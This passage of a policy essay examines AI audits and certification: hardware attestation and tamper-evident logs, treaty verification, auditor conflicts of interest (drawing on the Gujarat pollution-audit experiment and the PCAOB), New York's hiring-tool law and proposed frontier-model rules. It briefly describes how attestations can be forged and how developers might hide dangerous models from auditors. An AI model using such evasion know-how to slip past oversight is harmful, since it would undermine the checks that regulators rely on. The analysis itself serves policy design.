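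As proofs become cheaper, this kind of human review makes up a larger share of the total cost. The table uses invented figures for a project that starts with $4 million of work on proofs and $1 million on writing and reviewing the specification.

| Fall in the cost of proofs | Proofs | Specification and review | Total | Specification's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million | 20% |
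| 90% | $400,000 | $1 million | $1.4 million | 71% |
| 99% | $40,000 | $1 million | $1.04 million | 96% |

Cutting the cost of proofs by a factor of 100 cuts the cost of the whole project by less than a factor of five. AI can also help with specifications, for example by suggesting cases like the false refund, but people still have to decide whether the result is what they want. Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on specifications and assumptions, and part of her programme aims to help people write and check them. Some choices, such as how much risk of a blackout the public should accept, are political, and faster proofs don't help people agree on them.

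### Checking the hardware

A proof is useful only if the company runs the verified software. Ammann lists this as an open problem, since an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question. The same goes for an audit of a model. Hardware can provide some of the evidence, which is why the two highest AI Assurance Levels rely on compute accounts and tamper-evident logs.

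Some chips can attest to what software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which would change if even one character of the software changed. An inspector sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and the fingerprint together. The inspector can then confirm that a genuine chip produced the signature in response to this request, and that the fingerprint matches the approved software. A developer can fingerprint a model's weights in the same way.

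Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry has to alter every later one as well. An inspector who keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint will notice the change. But the company could still have written a false entry in the first place.

Response times can also show roughly where a chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server within five milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away by fibre, because the signal has to travel both ways. An operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

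| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Which software and model a chip loaded | What other chips ran |
| Tamper-evident log | That nobody changed the records later | That the records were true and complete |
| Compute accounting | Whether declared work explains the chips' use | What any unexplained work was for |
| Physical inspection | How many chips are on a site, and whether seals are intact | What the chips are computing |

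Together, these methods could show that a company ran version 3 of its model, with the approved filter, at a declared data centre, but not that version 3 is safe. If the original evaluation missed a dangerous ability, the model would still pass the hardware checks.

The owner of a data centre can also attack the chips directly. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for less than $1,000 that reads data travelling between a server's processor and memory. They used it to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems and forge attestations. This is a serious problem for a treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings. Inspectors would need seals, cameras or surprise visits as well as signed attestations.

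### Verifying an international agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could eventually check one another's compliance in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. A government that defeated the chips' security features would still have to evade the other five checks. Many of the technologies either don't exist yet or haven't been tested against determined attackers.

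Brundage and colleagues give a hypothetical price of several million dollars a year for auditing a company at AAL-4. That price doesn't cover the inspectors, equipment and administration of a treaty.

Under a treaty covering millions of AI chips, monitoring equipment could easily cost more than inspectors. Suppose, using invented figures, that a treaty covers five million chips in 200 data centres, and three inspectors visit each site for ten days, four times a year. At $2,000 per inspector per day, the visits would cost $48 million a year. Fitting every chip with a $500 monitoring device would cost $2.5 billion, although at $30,000 per chip, this would add less than 2% to the price of the hardware. Monitoring only some of the chips would be cheaper, but a government that knew which ones were monitored could do its secret work on the rest.

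For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget for checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons has been somewhat over €150 million a year. Its inspectors can weigh and measure that material, but AI inspectors would have to find out what a chip was computing without learning the company's secrets. Much of the equipment for doing so still has to be developed.

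## Who should pay the auditor, and who checks the auditor?

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. For a group of factories in India, researchers simultaneously changed who chose the pollution auditors, who paid them, and whether anyone re-checked their work. False reports fell by 80%. AI audits are harder to re-check than pollution readings, and there are very few frontier developers, so only part of this reform would work for AI.

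### How auditors come to compete on leniency

Suppose two firms each offer to audit a frontier developer for $500,000. One wants the logs of every training run and many hours with the engineers, while the other wants a few documents and a meeting. If either report would satisfy the law, the developer has good reason to pick the second firm. The first firm will then ask for less next time, so audits become less thorough even if nobody lies.

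Bullock predicts a race to the bottom under the Illinois law, which has developers hire and pay their own auditors. Auditors would compete to cause their customers the least difficulty. Eventually, he argues, only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would discourage a company from hiring an auditor who would approve anything.

Credit ratings provide some evidence for this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

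Three things could push auditors the other way: reputation, liability and licensing.

Concern for its reputation gives an auditor a reason to be accurate if someone other than the audited company values accuracy. An investor or insurer might ignore a report from a firm known for leniency, which would make that firm's reports worth less to developers. But Arthur Andersen had a reputation to protect as one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and it still approved the misleading accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The damage to its reputation then helped destroy the firm.

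Liability means that people harmed by an AI system could sue the auditor who approved it. The threat is weak if the harm is rare and much larger than the auditor's assets. Suppose a lenient audit adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 billion judgment against the auditor. The expected loss is $100,000, but an audit firm with only $10 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1,000. Keeping the client for another year is worth $500,000. (All these figures are invented.)

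Bullock's preferred remedy is licensing, which lets a government exclude bad auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would let federal officials set conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for audits, and revoke an auditor's licence. The Indian case shows that licensing does little if nobody checks the licensed auditor's work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat has required outside pollution audits at certain factories since 1996. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But each plant chose and paid its auditor, and nobody routinely checked the readings.

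Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500 at the time) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the required samples would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so the price alone suggested that some auditors weren't doing the work.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

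- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

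The researchers also sent engineers to re-check some of the plants that had stayed in the old system, to measure how honest their auditors were. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% actually did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the study.

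Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly in the plants covered by the reform, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut in emissions. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

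Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these figures tentative. The costs include pollution-control equipment but not the expense of running it, and the estimated value of cleaner air and water depends on strong assumptions.

Every plant in the new system got all four parts, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that part. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant that still chooses its auditor can shop for a lenient one, even if a central fund pays. If someone else chooses the auditor but nobody re-checks the work, the auditor can keep the fee and invent the readings.

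In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform across the state. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. The audited company can therefore still pay for the audit, provided it controls neither the choice of auditor nor the fee.

### What would carry over to AI

The re-checks worked because two honest people with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. Some AI tests can be re-checked in the same way. For example, a second assessor could rerun a fifth of the tests on the same version of a hiring model and compare the results. But honest auditors can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Even the experienced researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed before they discussed their choices. A second auditor's disagreement about a safety case is therefore little evidence that the first was dishonest or careless, so it would be unfair to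 cut the first auditor's pay.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI because there are so few companies and auditors. The experiment began with 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas six companies have signed the White House accord and very few groups can examine a frontier model in depth. If only three groups are qualified and two have worked for the developer, random assignment offers little choice. People to re-check the audits would be just as scarce. NTIA, a US federal agency, noted in an earlier report on AI accountability that talent is concentrated inside the AI companies, which limits independent evaluation.

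A new auditor also needs time to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings like this. A three-year term would make sense for AI if the developer couldn't end it early or decide whether to renew it.

Gujarat's regulator also used its powers. In the year before the experiment, it had temporarily cut off the utilities of almost 10% of the plants. By contrast, Bullock points out that the draft federal act would let officials penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but might not require the developer to act meaningfully on the auditor's findings. Local politics also helped. 3ie, which helped fund the research, credits Gujarat's history of court-supervised regulation, its citizen activists, and broad agreement, even among industries and auditors, that the old system had failed.

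The reform would therefore fit ordinary AI products better than frontier developers. Hiring tools, for example, have many sellers and many possible auditors, and at least some of the results are numbers that someone else can reproduce.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or the tool's seller, but the employer or seller still picks and pays the auditor.

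The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and compares each rate with that of the most-selected group. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can publish that figure and still comply with the audit law, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit. The rules cover only tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring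 the law.

The city's consumer and worker protection department could have found out, but it relied mainly on complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. Most of the comptroller's test calls to the city's information line about these tools never reached the department. Applicants also have trouble complaining about software they don't know an employer is using. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

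Gujarat's main problem was weak audits, while New York's was weak enforcement.

| | Gujarat before the reform | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with an audit | About 70% of eligible plants filed one | 18 of 391 employers published one |
| Accuracy of the audits | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance | The two investigations did not measure it |
| Action by the regulator | Frequent, and severe for the worst polluters | Rare, and mostly in response to complaints |

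Paying New York's auditors from a central fund would do little about employers that never hire one. The city would first need a list of which employers use the tools. It could get one by requiring every large employer to declare whether it does. Checking whether the audits are accurate would be worthwhile after that. The city would still have to decide what to do when an accurate audit shows a bad result.

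### Four ways to pay

An arrangement that keeps the audited company from influencing the auditor usually gives someone else that influence.

| Who pays | Who can distort the result | Added administration |
|---|---|---|
| The company, directly | The company, by threatening to hire someone else | Almost none |
| A fund that collects a levy from all developers | Whoever runs the fund, and large developers that lobby over its budget | Collecting the levy, setting fees, assigning auditors |
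| The government | Officials who want to protect an industry, or who use the same AI systems | Yearly budgets, contracts or permanent staff |
| An insurer | The insurer, which cares mainly about losses it would have to cover | Little for the state, but insurers need data on past losses |

Having developers pay auditors directly is the cheapest arrangement to run, and it can work reasonably well if an outside body re-checks the audits. But it gives developers the most control over what the auditor examines, since they can keep even an honest auditor away from a problem by leaving it out of the contract.

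A pooled levy is closest to the Gujarat experiment. Suppose six developers each need a $1 million audit every year, re-checking a fifth of the findings adds $1.2 million, and three people at $300,000 each run the fund. The total would be $8.1 million, 35% more than the $6 million for the audits alone. The extra $350,000 each is trivial for companies that spend billions on AI. The same three-person office would be expensive for a small-firm scheme that handled only a few cheap audits a year, but hundreds of firms could share the cost.

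Having the government pay the auditor removes the commercial conflict of interest but adds a political one. If a ministry has promoted a national AI company, its officials may not welcome a report that the company is careless. Legislators can also cut the testing body's budget after an unpopular finding. Giving the head of the body a fixed term and requiring it to publish its results would offer some protection.

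An insurer has a direct reason to assess risks accurately, because it loses money if it underestimates them. American fire insurers helped pay for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organisation, in the 1890s. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. If it covers a developer for up to $50 million, a $10 billion disaster costs it no more than a $50 million accident, so it may examine common failures carefully and spend little on investigating catastrophic ones. It also competes for customers, some of whom would prefer an insurer that asks fewer questions.

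Donors already pay for some evaluations of frontier AI. METR relies on donations and has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Developers therefore can't use a fee to pressure METR, but it still depends on them for access, which they can withdraw as easily as a fee. Donors can also influence which risks an assessor studies.

### Who checks the auditor

Accreditation is the usual way to check an assessor, but accreditors usually charge the assessors they supervise, which could create the same conflict of interest as when companies pay their own assessors. The EU avoids much of this problem by allowing only one accreditation body per country, so an assessor can't easily choose a lenient one.

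The United States has a more powerful check on financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created this nonprofit body in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It registers the firms that audit public companies, reviews a selection of their finished audits, and can fine a firm or ban it from the market. It inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and most others at least every three years. Another regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

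Public companies still choose and pay their own auditors under this system. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require it. The board therefore provides re-checks similar to Gujarat's, but it doesn't assign auditors at random.

The board's 2025 budget was about $400 million, raised mainly through a levy on public companies and brokers. That is four times what the federal draft would authorise for CAISI. A similar board for AI could be far smaller, since it would supervise only a handful of audit firms at first. A staff of 20 would cost about $9.3 million a year at the rate AVERI planned for its own staff.

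The best evidence that such a board works comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some countries let the board inspect these companies' auditors and others refused. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, but the comparison is stronger than a simple before-and-after study.

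The board's own results are harder to interpret. Its inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate the problem across all audits because the board deliberately picks many risky ones. The board reported that quality improved again in 2025 (covered in Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The six largest firms also had better results in their latest inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*).

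Fewer reported faults could mean better audits or more lenient inspectors. The board has also been under pressure to change. In June 2025 a tax bill in the US House of Representatives proposed dismantling it, according to PrimeGlobal's *Regulatory rollbacks in US auditing*. By December the SEC was reconsidering the conflict-of-interest rules for auditors and how the board inspects firms (Sibayan, 2025, *SEC’s Chief Accountant Discusses Audit Inspections, Conflict-of-Interest Rule Changes*). In July 2026 the Financial Times columnist Foley warned in *تغيير يهدد بإخفاء عيوب التدقيق المالي بالولايات المتحدة* that a change in oversight could hide flaws in audits. An AI oversight board would face similar lobbying, probably from much richer companies. Publishing each inspection's findings and how the board chose which audits to inspect would at least let outsiders see whether its standards were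 slipping.

### Who counts as an auditor under the White House accord

No such board supervises the auditors that companies have agreed to hire under the accord. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord also sets no deadline for those auditors to finish their work.

In November, two audit-firm executives criticised the accord's lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm assesses safety controls it helped a developer design. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' work.

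The other executive is Patrick Sullivan, vice president of strategy and innovation at the audit firm A-LIGN, according to CPA Academy's *Patrick Sullivan*. His article, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), calls for rules for "people like me". According to its summary, a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. This is the same race to the bottom that Bullock describes, but here the concern comes from an auditor who expects to lose business in it.

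Both executives' firms could profit from the rules they want. Desai discloses in her article that Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI assurance she discusses, and A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan* page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the certifications the firm offers. If the government required the kind of accreditation these firms already have, they would gain business, and a newer group that knows more about frontier models might have to wait. Desai partly allows for this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both have necessary skills, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. She also warns against making assessments too expensive for small developers.

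The gap they describe is real, whatever their motives. Wheeler (2026), who does not have an audit firm's stake in the answer, makes a related criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, an article for the Brookings Institution. He argues that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Some of the missing rules would cost very little. Each company could publish the name of its auditor, the fee, any other work the auditor does for it, and what the contract excludes. It could also promise not to dismiss the auditor before the report is published. Readers could then spot a fee too low to pay for a thorough audit, such as the 24,000 rupees paid in Gujarat. Testing whether auditors are competent would cost more, because someone would have to employ people who can repeat the auditors' work.

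## Must AI certification be large and expensive to be useful?

A certificate can be useful even if it covers few systems and comes from a small organisation. It is much less useful if unsound systems often pass, and preventing this at frontier developers takes deep, repeated checks. These checks can cost millions of dollars a year per company, but there are only a handful of such companies.

### Three meanings of "large"

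The size of a certification regime can mean how many systems it covers, how thoroughly assessors check each one, or how large the institution running it is. Existing and proposed arrangements combine these differently.

| Arrangement | Systems covered | Depth of the checks | Public institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's work at Anthropic | One company's | Deep | None |
| New York City's law on hiring tools | Many employers' | Shallow | Part of an existing department |
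| EU AI Act, for hiring tools | Every such tool sold in the EU | The company checks itself | Authorities in each EU country |
| FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers (proposed) | A few companies' | Deep and continuing | A new federal office |

Deep checks on a few companies can cost less in total than light checks on many products. Five AAL-3 audits at an assumed $5 million each would cost $25 million a year. Assessing 10,000 ordinary products would cost €400 million at €40,000 each, a price within the range of the sample bills based on BSI's prices.

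An argument for expanding certification in one way, such as examining developers more closely, doesn't justify expanding it in others, such as covering more systems. The possibility that developers will deceive their auditors is a reason to closely examine those with the means and motive to do so, but not to assess every customer-service chatbot. Similarly, the burden on small firms is a reason to exempt or help them, but not to relax the requirements for large ones.

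### The case for scale

The main argument for thorough audits is that a company can hide a dangerous model from an auditor who takes its word for most things. Small tests also miss rare failures, since it takes about three million clean runs to show a failure rate below one in a million. Because systems change within weeks, the auditor has to repeat the audit regularly.

Brundage and colleagues give a separate reason to cover every frontier developer. They warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones pay for audits while the public stays exposed to the least careful. Careful companies may then lose customers to cheaper or faster rivals. This argument applies to competitors whose products carry similar risks, so it supports covering all five or six frontier developers but has little bearing on a firm that sells hiring software.

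The argument for a strong institution is that a short-staffed one may not finish its evaluations in time. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release under this plan. If it missed its deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

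For example, suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each evaluation takes five people six weeks. The 30 evaluations would take 900 person-weeks, which would require about 20 full-time evaluators working 45 weeks a year. If CAISI had only ten evaluators, half the models would go on sale without a finished evaluation. Even 20 might fall behind if several developers released models in the same month.

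Khan suggests either matching the agency's funding to its workload or giving it a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline. An extension would cost the government little, but developers would have to wait for an understaffed agency. Khan expects expert salaries and secure computing for classified work to strain the proposed $100 million budget more than running the models would.

None of this requires a large audit industry. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster to set up than a new market of private ones, and more independent, since the companies wouldn't pay them. The number of assessments could still grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, so Khan thinks a mix of government and private assessors would also be reasonable.

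### Amodei's aviation model

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for an agency like the FAA or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

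Amodei writes that such rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when it wasn't clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He thinks the evidence is now strong enough, and his main example is the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would cover very few companies. It would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each covered developer would have to start working with at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law passing. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review.

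Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. It suggests the government could rate evaluators on the quality of their reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers in high-stakes cases, much as Gujarat assigns its pollution auditors.

Under one of the framework's several options for blocking unsafe models, the agency could act only on specific failures, such as a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency wouldn't rely on its own judgement of the risk, which would limit both its power and the staff it needed. But it would still need people who could tell whether an evaluator was competent and had enough information.

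Aviation regulators accept evidence of careful engineering because they have decades of flight records to compare it with. Frontier AI has no similar record linking a developer's procedures to the rate of serious accidents, so an FAA-style agency for AI would have to spend much more of its effort finding out which checks work.

### Would strict rules protect the largest companies?

Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has an interest in how the government regulates them. Its CEO's proposals for the government to block dangerous AI were sure to bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI has since endorsed a federal mandate too. In September it backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies, according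 to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Under Anthropic's thresholds, audit fees alone would probably not keep competitors out. A company that had just reached $500 million in AI revenue would spend 1% of it on a $5 million audit. A start-up below both financial thresholds would pay nothing.

Delay is a more serious barrier. If an evaluation takes three months, an established company can keep selling its older models, while a new competitor may have nothing to sell. Khan describes audits and pre-release tests as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer. The size of the barrier depends on where the government sets the threshold and who pays. A government could reduce it by giving a company's first covered model priority in the queue and paying for its evaluation.

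Large companies could also gain influence by helping to write the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. Otherwise, a law that treats every company alike could still favour those whose engineers chose the benchmarks. This influence seems a better reason for suspicion than the fees, and the concern applies even to a regime with very few tests.

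### The case for starting small

In 2024, Anthropic argued that the law should start by requiring a small set of well-scoped tests, and only for the largest and most computationally intensive systems. It called this a "minimal viable policy". It argued that regulations burden both companies and the government and are hard to remove once passed.

Anthropic also described a trade-off between a test's accuracy and how easy it is to run. An easy test achieves little if it doesn't measure safety, but an accurate test that is hard to run favours companies with more money and staff. Anthropic proposed testing in two stages partly to avoid this trade-off, because most systems would need only the fast automated stage.

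Shared tools and falling prices strengthen the case against governments requiring the most expensive checks now. Such a requirement might lock small firms into methods that will soon be out of date, and these firms already bear the heaviest costs relative to their revenue.

Supporters of deeper audits reply that a small, fixed set of tests is easy to game. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that when a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure instead of what it was supposed to represent. They also warn that a narrow scope lets a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance.

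A small regime can partly address this by keeping its questions secret, changing them often and letting the auditor follow up on anything suspicious. These measures require more skilled staff but not covering more systems. Anthropic's position has moved in this direction. Its 2026 framework still covers only the largest developers but asks for broader risk assessments and for ways to block or deter dangerous releases.

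### Auditing before the standards exist

Others object to creating an audit regime of any size before standards are agreed. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, wrote a letter opposing AB 1405, California's bill to create a register of AI auditors. It argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources.

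The California Chamber of Commerce also called the bill premature. At a hearing in July 2025, its representative warned that a register without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust", according to an AI-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

Supporters of the bill compared AI audits to financial audits. The comparison shows why audits are valuable once standards exist, but not that useful audits are possible without them. According to the California Legislature, the bill author's office argued that financial audits make capital markets more transparent and reduce risk, and that independent AI audits could play a similar role. But accountants check a company's books against established accounting rules, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally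 accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit.

A stronger reply is that the register didn't force anyone to buy an audit. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill neither required audits nor prescribed how to do them. It set minimum rules for people who sold audits anyway. If audit quality varies a lot, customers have more reason to know who the auditors are and how they work.

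The trade group Business Software Alliance (2026) raised a harder problem in its August 2026 letter opposing SB 813, the bill on independent verification organizations. It argued that a state designation makes an auditor look credible to customers and courts, but that the bill required no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of the auditor's methods. Legislators had by then removed the planned commission and made clear that audits were voluntary. But the bill also made certain audits relevant evidence in lawsuits, so companies might feel they had to buy one.

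These are good reasons not to give official approval to untested auditors, but weaker reasons to wait, because the people who write standards need to learn from real audits what works. The trade group would rather rely on international standards and impact assessments. But the international guidance for certifying AI products isn't due until late 2027, and in an impact assessment a company is still examining the likely effects of its own system.

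Certifying that a model is "safe enough" requires an agreed pass mark, which does not yet exist. An auditor doesn't need one to check whether a company ran the tests it reported, or whether the model on sale is the one it tested. A government could therefore begin with audits of specific factual claims like these and add certificates later.

California's law leaves room for smaller, less expensive certification. It takes effect on 1 January, and working groups will help identify safety standards, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

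The White House accord carries more of the risk that critics describe. According to Stan, the minimum standards due in January are internal standards for each company's technical safety controls. If each company writes its own, six auditors could be working to six different standards, which would make their reports hard to compare.

Khan's main worry is that, under OpenAI's plan, companies might for a time face neither state rules nor a working federal system. The plan would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety, which it could do quickly, while the federal tests and assessors would take years to develop. Keeping a small state scheme until its larger replacement works would avoid this gap.

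### What a pass is worth

A certificate is useful only if sound systems pass more often than unsound ones. Suppose 1,000 hiring systems apply, of which 800 are sound, meaning they meet the standard, and 200 are not. The assessor passes 95% of the sound ones, or 760. The value of the certificate depends on how many unsound systems also pass.

| Share of unsound systems that pass | Unsound systems certified | All systems certified | Chance that a certified system is sound |
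|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 950 | 80% |
| 60% | 120 | 880 | 86% |
| 10% | 20 | 780 | 97% |

If b is the share of unsound systems that pass, the chance in the last column is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × b)

When b is 95%, the certificate adds nothing, because a certified system has the same 80% chance of being sound as one an employer picks at random from the 1,000. When b is 60%, about one in seven certified systems is still unsound. When b is 10%, about one in 39 is.

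The improvement from 86% to 97% can justify a more expensive assessment if enough people rely on the result. Suppose each employer that buys an unsound system loses $200,000. The better certificate then saves each buyer about $22,000 on average. If the deeper assessment costs $500,000 more per system, it pays for itself once 23 employers buy each certified system. For a product with three customers, the cheaper assessment would be better.

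Deeper checks also add less when nearly all systems are already sound. If 99% of submitted systems were sound, even the best assessment in the table would raise a buyer's confidence only from 99% to 99.9%. That increase may still be worth paying for if a single unsound system could do enormous damage.

An average pass rate can hide a serious weakness in an audit. Suppose that half of the 200 unsound systems come from careless developers and half from developers who deliberately hide faults. A shallow audit might pass only 10% of the careless group but 95% of the deceptive one. It would then certify 105 unsound systems, and a pass would raise confidence that a system is sound to only 88%.

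Nobody has published pass rates like these for AI audits. A supervisor could estimate them by secretly submitting systems with known faults and counting how many pass. This would work fairly well for a hiring model, but it would be much harder to fake a whole frontier company that was deceiving its auditors.

False passes do more harm when a certificate carries legal protection. In 2025, one version of SB 813 would have shielded developers of certified AI from claims for personal injury and property damage, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. In the example above, if 60% of unsound systems passed, the bill would have shielded the developers of 120 of them, and people injured by those systems could have lost their right to compensation. Anthropic's 2026 framework argues that compliance alone shouldn't protect a company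 from liability.

### Random inspection

A regulator can save money by inspecting only some companies, as long as cheating is risky for all of them. Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping safety work, and the penalty if it gets caught is $100 million. If it cares only about expected cost, it will do the work when its chance of getting caught is above 10%, because at 10% the expected penalty equals the $10 million it would save.

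Inspections don't catch everything, so the regulator has to inspect more than 10% of companies. If inspecting a cheating company reveals the cheating half the time, the regulator needs to inspect just over 20% of them. If there are 50 companies and each inspection costs $1 million, it could inspect 11 a year for $11 million instead of all 50 for $50 million. Rewards for whistleblowers, which Brundage and colleagues include at AAL-4, could raise the chance of detection without more inspections.

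This approach keeps running costs down, but it needs an institution whose inspectors can arrive without warning and see what they ask for. Companies must also believe that the regulator will impose the penalty. Enforcement of New York City's hiring-tool law depended mainly on complaints, so employers had little reason to expect a surprise inspection or a penalty.

Penalties are also much less effective against honest mistakes. A company can't choose to fix a fault it doesn't know about. The threat of a fine may encourage it to look harder, but if the regulator inspects only a fifth of companies, it will have no chance to find four-fifths of the faults that companies' own staff missed.

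Fines can't undo irreversible harm either. Khan makes this point about liability for a catastrophic release, where a court can punish the developer only after the catastrophe has happened. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, an assessor always has to check it before release.

Some companies can't pay the penalty. If a start-up could pay only $20 million before going bankrupt, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% to deter it. If it could pay only $10 million, even certain detection wouldn't be enough. A very large company that expects to earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early, by contrast, can treat a $100 million fine as a business expense. Anthropic's framework proposes penalties that scale with global revenue and increase for repeated violations, which would help deter large companies but not start-ups.

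Random inspection therefore works best against deliberate, reversible violations by companies that can pay, such as an established employer that skips a required bias audit.

### When an audit pays for itself

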